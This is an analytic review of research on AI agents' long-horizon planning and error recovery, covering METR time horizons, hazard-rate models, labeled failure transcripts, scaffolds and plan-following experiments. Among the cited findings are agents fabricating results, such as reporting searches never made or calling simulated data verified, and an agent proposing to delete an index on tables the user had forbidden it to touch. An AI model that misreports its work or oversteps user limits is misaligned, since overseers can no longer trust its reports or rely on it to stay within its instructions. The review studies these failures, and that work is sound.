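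The design job tested lookahead only if the agent could not recover from a wrong choice, and in most of METR's tasks it can. Very few penalize a single mistake heavily, apart from submitting an answer too early, whereas one blunder can lose a chess game. Few require the agent to ration a limited resource. The environment usually changes only when the agent acts, so the agent loses nothing by stopping to try something. Kwa and colleagues list all of these as differences from real work, and say they avoided tasks that heavily penalize single mistakes partly to keep down the cost of human attempts.

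In conditions like these, trial and correction can replace a good deal of planning ahead. The agent changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error and changes the line again. It doesn't need to know in advance which change will work, as long as it can recognise one that does. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models relative to the tasks' length support this account, because they rule out this approach. Each requires the agent to work out a hidden function when every probe of the function is costly, so the agent has to choose its probes with some thought about how it will use the results.

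To measure such differences, Kwa and colleagues drew up sixteen "messiness" factors. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of them applied to each task in HCAST and RE-Bench, the two collections of longer tasks. The factors most relevant to lookahead are these:

- The task involves a scarce resource that the agent cannot easily replenish, such as a limited number of guesses.
- The agent cannot easily put things back as they were at the start.
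- A fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half that permanently lowers the best possible score.
- The environment changes in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing.

Other factors have less to do with planning, such as whether a person has to score the result or whether the task comes from real life. Each factor counts for one point. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The team estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each extra point, the success rate was about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict.

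The trend over time was much the same for messier and tidier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both groups. This suggests that AI had not improved only on the tidiest tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether agents look further ahead. The comparison adds up all sixteen messiness factors, so a task can count as messier because of how the agent's work is scored, even if it involves no irreversible choices. Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy compared with a research paper. Agents that made fewer mistakes would also improve in both groups, whether or not they looked further ahead. Comparing only tasks with scarce resources or irreversible mistakes would test planning more directly, but the suite has so few of them that the result might have been too noisy to interpret.

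METR chose factors that it expected to trouble current models, so its results may exaggerate how much messiness matters in general.

### Objections to time as a scale

A more basic objection is that difficulty has no single scale that time could represent. Copying out a dictionary by hand, winning over a hostile neighbor and proving a new theorem could each take a year, and it is hard to say in what sense they are equally difficult. Nobody explains a physicist's greatness by the length of the tasks she could finish. Critics conclude that a measure that explains so little about how human agents differ is unlikely to capture agency in machines.

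In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised a problem with using human time to measure difficulty. He pointed out to Rein, one of the researchers who built METR's time horizon measure, that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long over it as others take to multiply two-digit numbers by hand, though the equation seems harder. This shows that human time is a poor general guide to difficulty, but I don't think it invalidates METR's measure. AI systems may have different limits from people, so a scale that fails to rank physicists by ability could still rank language models. METR also makes a narrower claim for the time horizon than the objection assumes.

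Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models could already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but they still failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight, and a scale of expertise would miss those failures. By timing people who already have the expertise, METR hopes to measure something like the number of actions a task needs, and perhaps "something like agency more broadly". Rein called this speculative and granted that some tasks fit it badly. He said one of the longest, finding two inputs that a modified version of the old algorithm MD5 turns into the same output, depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

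The number of actions would be a poor measure of planning even if METR could isolate it, because the sixteen faults may need as many actions as the trading store. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing tests for agents that work through a command line, also warns against making a task harder by making it bigger, and adds that "Real difficulty is conceptual." Task writers who take that advice will produce problems that take people a long time because the idea is hard to find, so the times people take on them would mean something rather different from Rein's.

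The measure can also be criticized for mixing difficulty with consistency. An agent may fail a long task because it can't work out how to solve it, or because it makes a mistake on a step it is able to do. METR's longest tasks have both more steps and harder steps than its shortest ones, so a rising horizon could come from better problem-solving, fewer mistakes or both.

METR's data contain some evidence against the view that random slips explain most failures. If they did, repeated attempts at the same task should often give different results. Assuming that attempts are independent and that a task's length determines the chance of success, a model's attempts at a task should all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did in 83%. Results that depend this heavily on the task, as GPT-5's also did, mean that difficulty matters more than it would if agents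 failed only through random slips. But the difficulty could just as easily come from a missing fact or an unfamiliar tool as from a plan the model failed to form.

One result in the reanalysis suggests that hours matter less to METR's chart than they seem to. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the suite, as an examiner might grade students on a test whose questions vary in difficulty, without converting it into hours. After they stretched and shifted these estimates to fit, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's figures therefore work well as a measure of general ability on these software tasks, whatever one thinks of time as the unit. This ability includes anything that helps a model pass, so better planning would raise it, but so would wider knowledge or fewer typing errors.

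Difficulty might not keep rising with human time as tasks get longer. The tasks in the reanalysis stop at about thirty hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the relationship holds beyond that. The kind of work changes too. According to METR's note, every task in its original suite was self-contained and none involved going back and forth with a person, while most jobs that take people months involve working with others.

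## What success curves show about recovery from errors

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and how it falls might show whether the agent recovers from its mistakes. If every mistake ended the run, each extra hour should cut the chance of success by the same proportion. An agent that can undo mistakes might lose less with each extra hour. From 2025 on, researchers analyzed METR's data with methods that statisticians had long used to study patients and machine parts, and some drew conclusions about recovery that the data can't support.

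### A constant chance of failure

The methods come from survival analysis, and their central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. As on METR's chart, the length of a stretch is the time a person takes to complete it. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, that an agent's hazard rate stays the same throughout a task.

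Write S(t) for the chance that an agent completes a task of length *t*. If the hazard is constant, the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends only on how long the stretch is, so S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b). Among smoothly falling curves, only exponentials have this property. Since S equals one half at the 50% task horizon *h*, the curve must be

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The chance of success halves with every additional *h* of task length, as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. An agent with a horizon of one hour has about a 1.2% chance of failing in any minute, however far into the task it is. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

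Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them. He also thought it suggested that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

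Under the constant-hazard model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322), because three stretches that each have an 80% chance of success give 0.8³, or about 51%. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that across models the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with the 3.1 times a constant hazard predicts. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard matched to their 50% horizon implies, and they turned out to do better on long ones.

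### A hazard that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If the shape parameter *k* is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rises over time if *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.6, the chance of failing in the next minute is 1.7% six minutes into a task, 0.7% after an hour and 0.4% after four hours.

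Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while the people who did METR's tasks had a value of about 0.37, so their hazard fell much faster. Better models did not have a lower *k*. Their progress came from the curve's other parameter, the scale (*h* in the formula above), which stretches the whole curve to longer tasks.

Hamilton thinks the low human *k* suggests that people are better than AI agents at correcting errors. Larger models make fewer errors at every stage, he argues, but they haven't acquired the human ability to fail less and less as a task goes on. For comparison, a blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. He suggests that agents may need something similar.

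In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's analysis had changed his mind, and that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because every model had a *k* significantly below 1, and he puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. This led him to expect a *k* close to the human value, but its estimated *k* was ordinary. He thought noise might be responsible.

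The curves give quite different predictions for an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour:

| Curve | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on a four-hour task | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 19 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 9 minutes |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.86 | 77% | 23% | 12 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (the human value) | 66% | 31% | 3 minutes |

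On the four-hour task, the constant-hazard curve's prediction differs clearly from the other two, but the Weibull and logistic curves differ by only three percentage points, far too little for METR's data to distinguish them. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. In a March note, METR (2026) reached the same conclusion by a stricter method, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and testing how well each curve predicted results on that family. The Weibull and the ordinary logistic did about equally well, and a logistic with the same slope for every model did best. That suggests the differences in slope between models are mostly noise, which may fully explain the puzzle about Opus 4.5.

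The last row of the table also shows that a low *k* isn't an advantage in itself. With the same 50% horizon, an agent with the human value of *k* would do better on a four-hour task but worse on a fifteen-minute one.

A steady *k* also fits the finding that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), another version of Ord's essay, argues that all horizons can grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor at every point in a task, whatever the shape of the curve. This is exact only for a constant hazard. On a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6, all horizons double when the hazard falls by about a third. Agents seem to have become less likely to fail at every stage of a task, but their risk of failure doesn't seem to drop more steeply after a good start than it did for earlier agents.

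### Fewer slips or better repair

A falling hazard may reflect recovery, because one kind of recovery produces it. Suppose an agent breaks something about once an hour and takes half an hour on average to fix it. After a while, its work will be in good order two thirds of the time. Because its mistakes are temporary, extra length hardly lowers its success rate, and it will pass two thirds of its tasks whether they take eight hours or sixteen.

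Other kinds of recovery don't change the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent slips on 5% of steps but immediately repairs 80% of its slips. Each step then has a 1% chance of going wrong and staying wrong, so the agent completes a 100-step task 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. An agent that slips on only 1% of steps and never repairs anything has the same success rate at every task length.

Both agents have a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of 69 steps, even though the first agent repairs four slips out of five. A constant hazard therefore doesn't imply poor recovery, contrary to what Ord inferred in 2025.

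Growth in the horizon is just as ambiguous. If training halves the first agent's slip rate to 2.5%, it will complete the 100-step task 61% of the time and its horizon will double to 138 steps. The same thing happens if it still slips on 5% of steps but repairs 90% of its slips instead of 80%. In general, an agent with a slip rate *s* that repairs a share *r* of its slips completes a task of *n* steps with probability

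(1 − s(1 − r))^n

and a success curve can reveal only the product s(1 − r). Of the two, only better repair is clearly a part of planning. When Kwa and colleagues credited agents with adapting better to mistakes, they were relying on transcripts and not on the curve.

### Easy and hard tasks on the same curve

A hazard can also appear to fall even if no agent recovers from its errors. METR compares success on one-hour tasks with success on different two-hour tasks, rather than following an agent through the first hour of a task and then the second, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

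Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a constant hazard of 0.1 failures per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 failures per hour. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 90% of the time if the task is easy and 14% if it is hard, or 52% overall. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds 42% of the time overall. Read as a survival curve, these figures imply that the agent has a 52% chance of surviving the first hour and an 80% chance of surviving the second for runs that survive the first, even though the hazard within each task never changes. The chance rises because the agent fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour, so about 87% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

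Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay, so its absence from his retraction is a little surprising. The possibility also weakens the evidence that persuaded him. He was impressed that *k* was below 1 for every model, but all the models attempted tasks from the same suite. If that suite mixes easy and hard tasks, every model will have a *k* below 1 for the same reason, and the agreement between models adds little.

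Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, by putting tasks at the wrong length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert guesses it uses when it has no successful attempts fall within a factor of four. Some tasks listed at thirty minutes are therefore really two-hour tasks, and an agent's failures on them make it look unreliable at short lengths. METR tried to correct for this effect for Claude Opus 4.6 by simulating noisier times and extrapolating backwards. The correction reduced the ratio between the model's 50% and 80% horizons from about ten to six, although METR warns that it is very uncertain.

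A few odd failures on easy tasks can have a large effect on estimated time horizons. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under fifteen minutes to successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, because the logistic curve no longer had to flatten to fit those failures. This left the 50% horizon less than five times as long as the 80% horizon. The gap between the two therefore depends partly on why a very capable model sometimes fails a ten-minute task, and not only on how agents cope with longer tasks.

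Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that any logistic horizon curve with a β of 1 or less is exactly what some mixture of tasks would produce if every task had a constant hazard. The gaps that Kwa and colleagues found put β in that range. Such a curve could also come from tasks whose hazards all rise. A fitted Weibull *k* of 0.6 therefore shows only that the *k* within tasks is at least 0.6, and a better fit wouldn't change that. In one simulation, Zhao gave each task a constant hazard that differed between tasks and got a fitted *k* of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the leading models.

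METR runs each agent several times on each task, which offers a way around this. If the hazard within a task is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice in a row as to pass a two-hour task with the same hazard once. In the mixture above, the agent passes one-hour tasks twice in a row 42% of the time, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. The two rates would match for any mixture of constant hazards, as long as the mixture is the same at both lengths. If the hazard fell during a task, the agent would pass two-hour tasks more often than it passed one-hour tasks twice in a row, because the second hour would be safer than the first, and if the hazard rose, it would pass them less often.

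Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard, even when comparing only runs that METR had launched at different times. Zhao found the same for nine of ten leading models in METR's newer data, but for none of the ten when using only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated.

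The rising hazard is the less certain result. It assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a two-hour task is a one-hour task that goes on for another hour, which METR's data can't test. It might mean that errors compound, or only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and coding. The proof that the curve alone can't establish a falling hazard is more secure, since it follows from decades-old classical results about mixtures.

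### The human curve

To Hamilton, the difference between people and agents seemed the clearest sign that people correct errors better. People succeeded in about half their attempts at tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure at each moment had stayed constant, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. A Weibull curve with Hamilton's *k* of 0.37 gives 22%. Hamilton's explanation is that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

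But METR's pay scheme gave people a reason to fail early. Workers received bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than others, so someone who was struggling could often earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on. Kwa and colleagues paid people for up to eight hours per task and would have expected a human horizon of about eight hours. They consider the measured horizon of an hour and a half artificially low and say it isn't directly comparable with the horizons of AI models.

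Early quitting could lower the human *k* a lot. In a hypothetical example, people abandon a quarter of their attempts for reasons unrelated to the task's length, such as boredom or the wrong expertise, and otherwise have a constant hazard with a half-life of four hours. They would succeed on 72% of fifteen-minute tasks and 19% of eight-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a *k* of about 0.47, even though nobody in the example gets better at avoiding or correcting errors during a task. Quitting could also make *k* too high if people gave up mainly on the longest tasks, because their success would then fall faster with length.

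The human curve also pools many people, while each AI curve describes one model. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a group of people with different skills will show a falling hazard even if each person's hazard is constant, because the weaker ones tend to fail early and the stronger ones remain. Some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may still come from people's ability to recover. Estimating how much would require new human attempts in which each person tried many tasks and the pay didn't reward giving up.

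### What records of individual runs could show

Determining whether an agent makes fewer errors or repairs them better requires data on what happens during a run. The most direct approach is to mark every error in the record of each run, along with whether the agent noticed it and how long it took to fix it. This gives separate error and repair rates. If an agent's horizon doubled only because it makes errors half as often, the records will contain about half as many errors per hundred steps, and the agent will repair the same share of them as before.

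*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a statistical method that would also work for studying slips that an agent leaves uncorrected. The paper models when an agent first makes a claim that ends its part in an episode of up to twenty steps. The hazard at each step depends on the experimental conditions and on a baseline for that step. The baseline can rise or fall freely, so the researchers don't have to assume the shape of the curve in advance.

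Measurements per step may not agree with METR's curves. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard per step accelerates, with success collapsing in as few as sixteen steps when agents direct themselves. It counts agents' steps, while METR's curves use human hours, and a hazard can rise on one scale and fall on the other. The hazard can also accelerate even when agents are fairly good at repairing errors, for instance if they fix most slips but the ones they miss make later slips more likely.

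Zhao proposes scoring the same task at several points, so that the first hour and the first two hours of an eight-hour task each count as separate tasks, and running the agent many times on each. This removes the mixture problem because the same easy and hard tasks appear at every length. It shows whether the hazard falls within a task, but the hazard might fall only because the second half of the task is easy.

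Zhao also proposes inserting errors deliberately. A tester could copy a half-finished project, introduce a fault, such as a function that silently drops the last row of a table, and let an older and a newer agent continue from there in the same scaffold. Because neither agent made the mistake, the difference in how often they fix it reflects their ability to repair errors, not their tendency to make them. To measure the slip rate, the tester could start both agents from a correct copy and count new faults. By the usual calculation, the tester would need around 200 inserted errors per agent to have an 80% chance of telling a repair rate of 80% from one of 90%.

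Deciding what counts as an error is harder. An agent that runs a command to find out whether it works has made no mistake if the command fails. Counting such failures as errors would make an agent that experiments look both careless and excellent at recovery. A sensible rule might count only changes that would make the final result wrong if left uncorrected, but applying it takes a judge who understands the task.

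An inserted error may also be easier for an agent to catch than one of its own. An agent that misread the instructions will probably check its work against the same misreading, whereas an error inserted by someone else conflicts with what it expects to find. Some inserted errors should therefore come from the agent's own earlier failed runs, with the reasoning that led to them left in its context.

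## How agents keep subgoals and correct mistakes in long runs

Researchers who read agents' logs have mostly labeled what went wrong rather than measured how often agents make and correct mistakes. Their labels still show which kinds of failure have become rarer and which persist.

### METR's labeled failures

Kwa and colleagues randomly sampled 31 failed runs from GPT-4 1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and 32 from o1, which it released about a year later. They gave each failure one label.

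| Label | GPT-4 1106, failures | o1, failures | GPT-4 1106, share of all runs | o1, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 | 14% | 10% |
| Abandoning the task early | 8 | 16 | 18% | 23% |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 | 27% | 3% |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1% |

The last two columns are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each label's share of the sampled failures by the model's failure rate on HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. That rate was 70% for GPT-4 1106 and 46% for o1.

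On these estimates, the share of runs in which an agent got stuck repeating itself fell by 24 percentage points, the same amount by which o1's success rate rose. Planning failures stayed at about 9% of runs. They rose from four to six in the sample, but o1 failed less often overall, so the rise doesn't mean that it planned worse. Those counts are also too small to show a difference either way, whereas a gap as wide as twelve against two would arise by chance only about one time in 400.

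Because o1 succeeded at more tasks and its failures came on harder ones, a steady rate of planning failures could hide some improvement. Kwa and colleagues also counted a failure as poor planning only when the agent's overall plan was unworkable or its chosen tools could not do the job. If an agent submitted an answer before looking at all the files it needed, they classified the failure as early abandonment, even though the agent had dropped a subgoal or never formed one. On a broader definition, several of o1's sixteen abandoned tasks might count as planning failures.

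Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons to four causes, which include adapting to mistakes but not planning. The recoveries they describe are fairly modest. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a misplaced backslash into a Python file, tried many times to fix it, and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, made the problem worse with several quick edits, and then rewrote the whole file. Claude noticed that its approach was failing and changed it, which is full error recovery, but it looked no further ahead than the next repair.

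In the same transcripts, agents rarely looked ahead to avoid errors. The instructions for one task about a programming interface mentioned a local documentation file. Even agents that succeeded typically began by guessing how the interface worked, and read the file only after an error. In another task, agents had to open a file in an unknown encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the right encoding.

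### Errors with and without a warning

By 2026, most leading agents could recover from an error if something in the environment alerted them to it. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, into one shared survival game for seven hours. All ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for coding agents, with the same prompt and tools. Each agent had to feed its character, gather materials, make equipment, build and fight. It could issue single actions or write programs that kept running between calls to the model.

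Every agent whose character ran out of food eventually found some, and every agent whose building site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight later made the item or won a fight. Recovery could take many attempts, though. The game rejected 468 placements by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro for invalid sites before seven succeeded. If a limit had ended the run sooner, METR might well have labeled this as repeating failed actions.

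Agents did worse when nothing prompted them. A house in the game has 37 pieces, and the game keeps a running count of them. The door lock is not one of the 37. It takes two units of wood and one stone, and the guide explains it on the same page as the house. Five agents finished all 37 pieces, which takes hundreds of trips for materials. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder then fitted the lock, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities as soon as the count was complete.

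Lin and colleagues interpret this as agents losing detail over a long run, and think the counter kept them on course only until it filled up. That may be right, but the researchers asked the agents to read the guide and play, and never made a locked door a goal. Sonnet 5.5 and Astra may have forgotten the lock, decided it wasn't worth the trouble, or never taken it up as an aim. Each system also played only once, and another run might have gone differently.

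Preparation is slightly better evidence of lookahead, because its benefit comes later. Twelve of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and few of those got past the second floor of a dungeon. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, reached the fifth floor and beat two bosses. It built no house, so some of its combat advantage may come from how it spent its time.

The number of actions an agent took was a poor measure of its progress. Gemini 4 Argon finished its house and lock in a run of 1,935 actions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 13,117 and built a single piece. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents handled repetitive jobs. The stronger agents wrote a script, corrected it until it worked and let it run, while the weaker ones mostly chose each step separately. An agent that uses scripts may plan what each script should do and leave the individual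 steps to the script.

A mistaken belief often produces no error message, even when the evidence against it is already in the agent's context. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such cases in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, tracing each failure back to the earliest error that led to it. Most of the runs involved answering questions that needed web searches, files or code.

The original error came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the runs where its position could be measured. About 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search the agent had never made. In 68 of the 95 records, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried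 on. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of the responses removed part of the original error, and none removed all of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent ended up in a similar loop. In another run, which the researchers use as an illustration, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

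These numbers don't measure how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures and so leaves out any agent that corrected its mistake and went on to succeed. In 11 of 88 runs, human labelers had blamed a step before the error that Wang, Wen and colleagues identified, and in most of those runs the agent had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed because of another one. The researchers used a language model for their labeling, and no person has yet checked a sample of it. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, so the agents are older than those in the survival game. Still, the pattern matches what METR's readers saw. Agents could change their actions more easily than they could question an assumption.

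Forgetting can also end a long run in which each decision is easy. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that every model tested on Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, had runs that derailed. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Avoiding these mistakes doesn't require much lookahead, but an agent must remember that a delivery is due and act on it when it arrives. Those results date from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

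In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks to see how failures changed. They covered web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families. They lengthened some tasks by inserting steps that no solution could skip, such as a permission check before editing a file, and others by combining several separate tasks into one.

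Success held steady or declined slowly at first as steps were added, then dropped sharply. A constant chance of failure per added step would give a smoother decline, so the extra steps may interfere with each other, or the agents may have run into a limit such as the size of their context. The researchers also had a language model label the failures. They conclude that planning errors and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, and that better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

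The second half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence, partly because the planning-error category includes wrong commands and syntax errors made while carrying out a sound plan, as well as bad decomposition of a goal. Kwa and colleagues would probably have classified many of these execution errors differently. Combining separate tasks also makes failure more likely even if no task affects another, as with the sixteen unrelated faults. Two experts who labeled the same 40 failures agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

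Of the failure categories Wang, Bai and colleagues describe, catastrophic forgetting bears most directly on how agents keep subgoals. In one of their examples, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on them. A larger context window would not prevent this kind of failure, because the agent doesn't apply a rule that is still in its context.

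### What the scaffold contributes

Engineers try to prevent such lapses by having the scaffold do some of the remembering. An agent can write its plan to a file and reread it later, or keep a to-do list that the scaffold puts back into the context at intervals. When a run outgrows the model's context window, the scaffold may replace older messages with a summary. With a good list, an agent that would otherwise have to recall an unfinished aim only has to read it. The count of house pieces in the survival game probably worked in the same way. (Whether a plan kept by a scaffold is the agent's own is a separate question.)

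*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, and that the scaffold often limits task length. It also reports that researchers have not worked out how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Some growth in task length could therefore come from better scaffolds, without any improvement in the models' planning.

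A scaffold such as METR's triframe can supply planning at every step. Before each command, triframe has the model write a plan and propose three commands that follow it. The model then proposes three more without regard to the plan, to widen its options. It scores each of the six twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the command with the highest average.

Triframe makes the model compare options before each action, which at least looks like means-end reasoning. It does little to help the model maintain subgoals, because the model writes a new plan for each command. Unlike the R-Max program, it also doesn't calculate where a command leads. The model scores the options by its own judgment, so the scores are only as good as its ability to predict results.

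METR used triframe for o1 because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and feedback in METR's basic scaffold, which GPT-4 1106 used. Triframe may account for part of the drop in repeated failures from twelve to two, since an agent that has to produce three alternatives to its plan before every command is less likely to run the same failing command again. METR also spent two to three engineer-weeks on getting good performance from o1, much more than on most of the other models.

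Triframe can't explain the whole improvement, however. Kwa and colleagues saw better recovery from GPT-4o onward, and both GPT-4o and the Claude model that rewrote its file ran in the basic scaffold. Recovery therefore improved in the models themselves, although METR's labels don't show by how much.

A scaffold can also make an agent worse by discarding information. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 30 household tasks in a text game, five times each under four policies. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0% with just its instructions and the last four messages. It succeeded in 20.7% when it also kept the plan, and in 24.7% with occasional reminders.

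So preserving the plan didn't make up for the lost history, perhaps because an agent also needs to know which cupboards it has opened and what it is carrying. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't keep each task's results and so couldn't test the differences statistically, and because Llama 3.1 is a 2024 model. Their scaffold also deleted old messages without summarizing them, and a good summary might have done better.

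Some failures that look like an agent's mistakes come from its scaffold. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those runs, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers had blamed one of the agents for these failures, usually the one that browsed the web.

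### Whether written plans steer actions

The plans in a transcript are evidence about how an agent chooses its actions only if the agent follows them, and a model may write plans without using them. To test whether an agent uses its plan, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the actions change.

The largest such test, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), examined 21,120 runs in which agents repaired faults in real software. The scaffold's usual prompt contains a four-part plan: explore the code, reproduce the fault with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models with this plan and with seven alterations, which included removing the plan, dropping or adding a part, changing the order and repeating the plan every five steps.

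They scored how closely a run followed its plan on three measures: the share of the planned parts it included, the share that came in the right order, and how far it avoided adding unplanned parts. The overall score is the cube root of their product. An agent that tried to reproduce the fault before exploring the code but otherwise followed the plan gets 1, 0.75 and 1, for an overall score of about 0.91.

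Without a plan, agents followed workflows they had learned in training. Devstral-small, a coding model, still mostly went through the usual four parts. GPT-5 mini did much the same, though often without reproducing the fault, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to explore and then patch. Every model repaired fewer faults without the plan, but the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose learned workflows were similar to the plan. So a log that shows either of these two models working in the recommended order is weak evidence that the plan guided it.

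Removing a single step from the written plan gives better evidence that the plan matters. When the plan left out reproducing the fault, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did so less consistently than when they had no plan, and they repaired noticeably fewer faults. The models seem to have skipped the step because the plan did. An incomplete plan could thus do more harm than none, because it replaced a workflow that had worked well.

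Conversely, each model repaired between four and 16 faults only without the plan, after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the instruction to reproduce the fault had led the agent to write an incorrect test, which it then spent the run trying to satisfy. A good planner would have dropped that subgoal once it stopped helping.

Models also tended to depart from plans that went against their habits. When the plan called for patching first and reproducing the fault afterward, Devstral-small still reproduced it first. Repeating the usual plan every five steps improved success for all four models, which suggests that the plan's influence fades as the context fills. The DeepSeek-R1 results deserve less weight, because altered plans often led it to write commands in a format the scaffold could not run. This happened in 349 of 497 tasks when the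 plan left out reproducing the fault, so much of its drop in success has little to do with planning.

These experiments show that a written plan can change what an agent does. However, the scaffold supplied the same list for every fault, so the list did not fully meet the earlier standard for telling a plan from a recitation, which also requires a plan to depend on the job.

Mehta and Datta used a scaffold that asked the model, early in each task, to write a plan listing its actions, such as which cupboard to open and what to put where. Afterward they fed the model the same record of actions and results twice, with and without the exchange about the plan, and compared its hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next words. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of numbers, which is zero when both point the same way.

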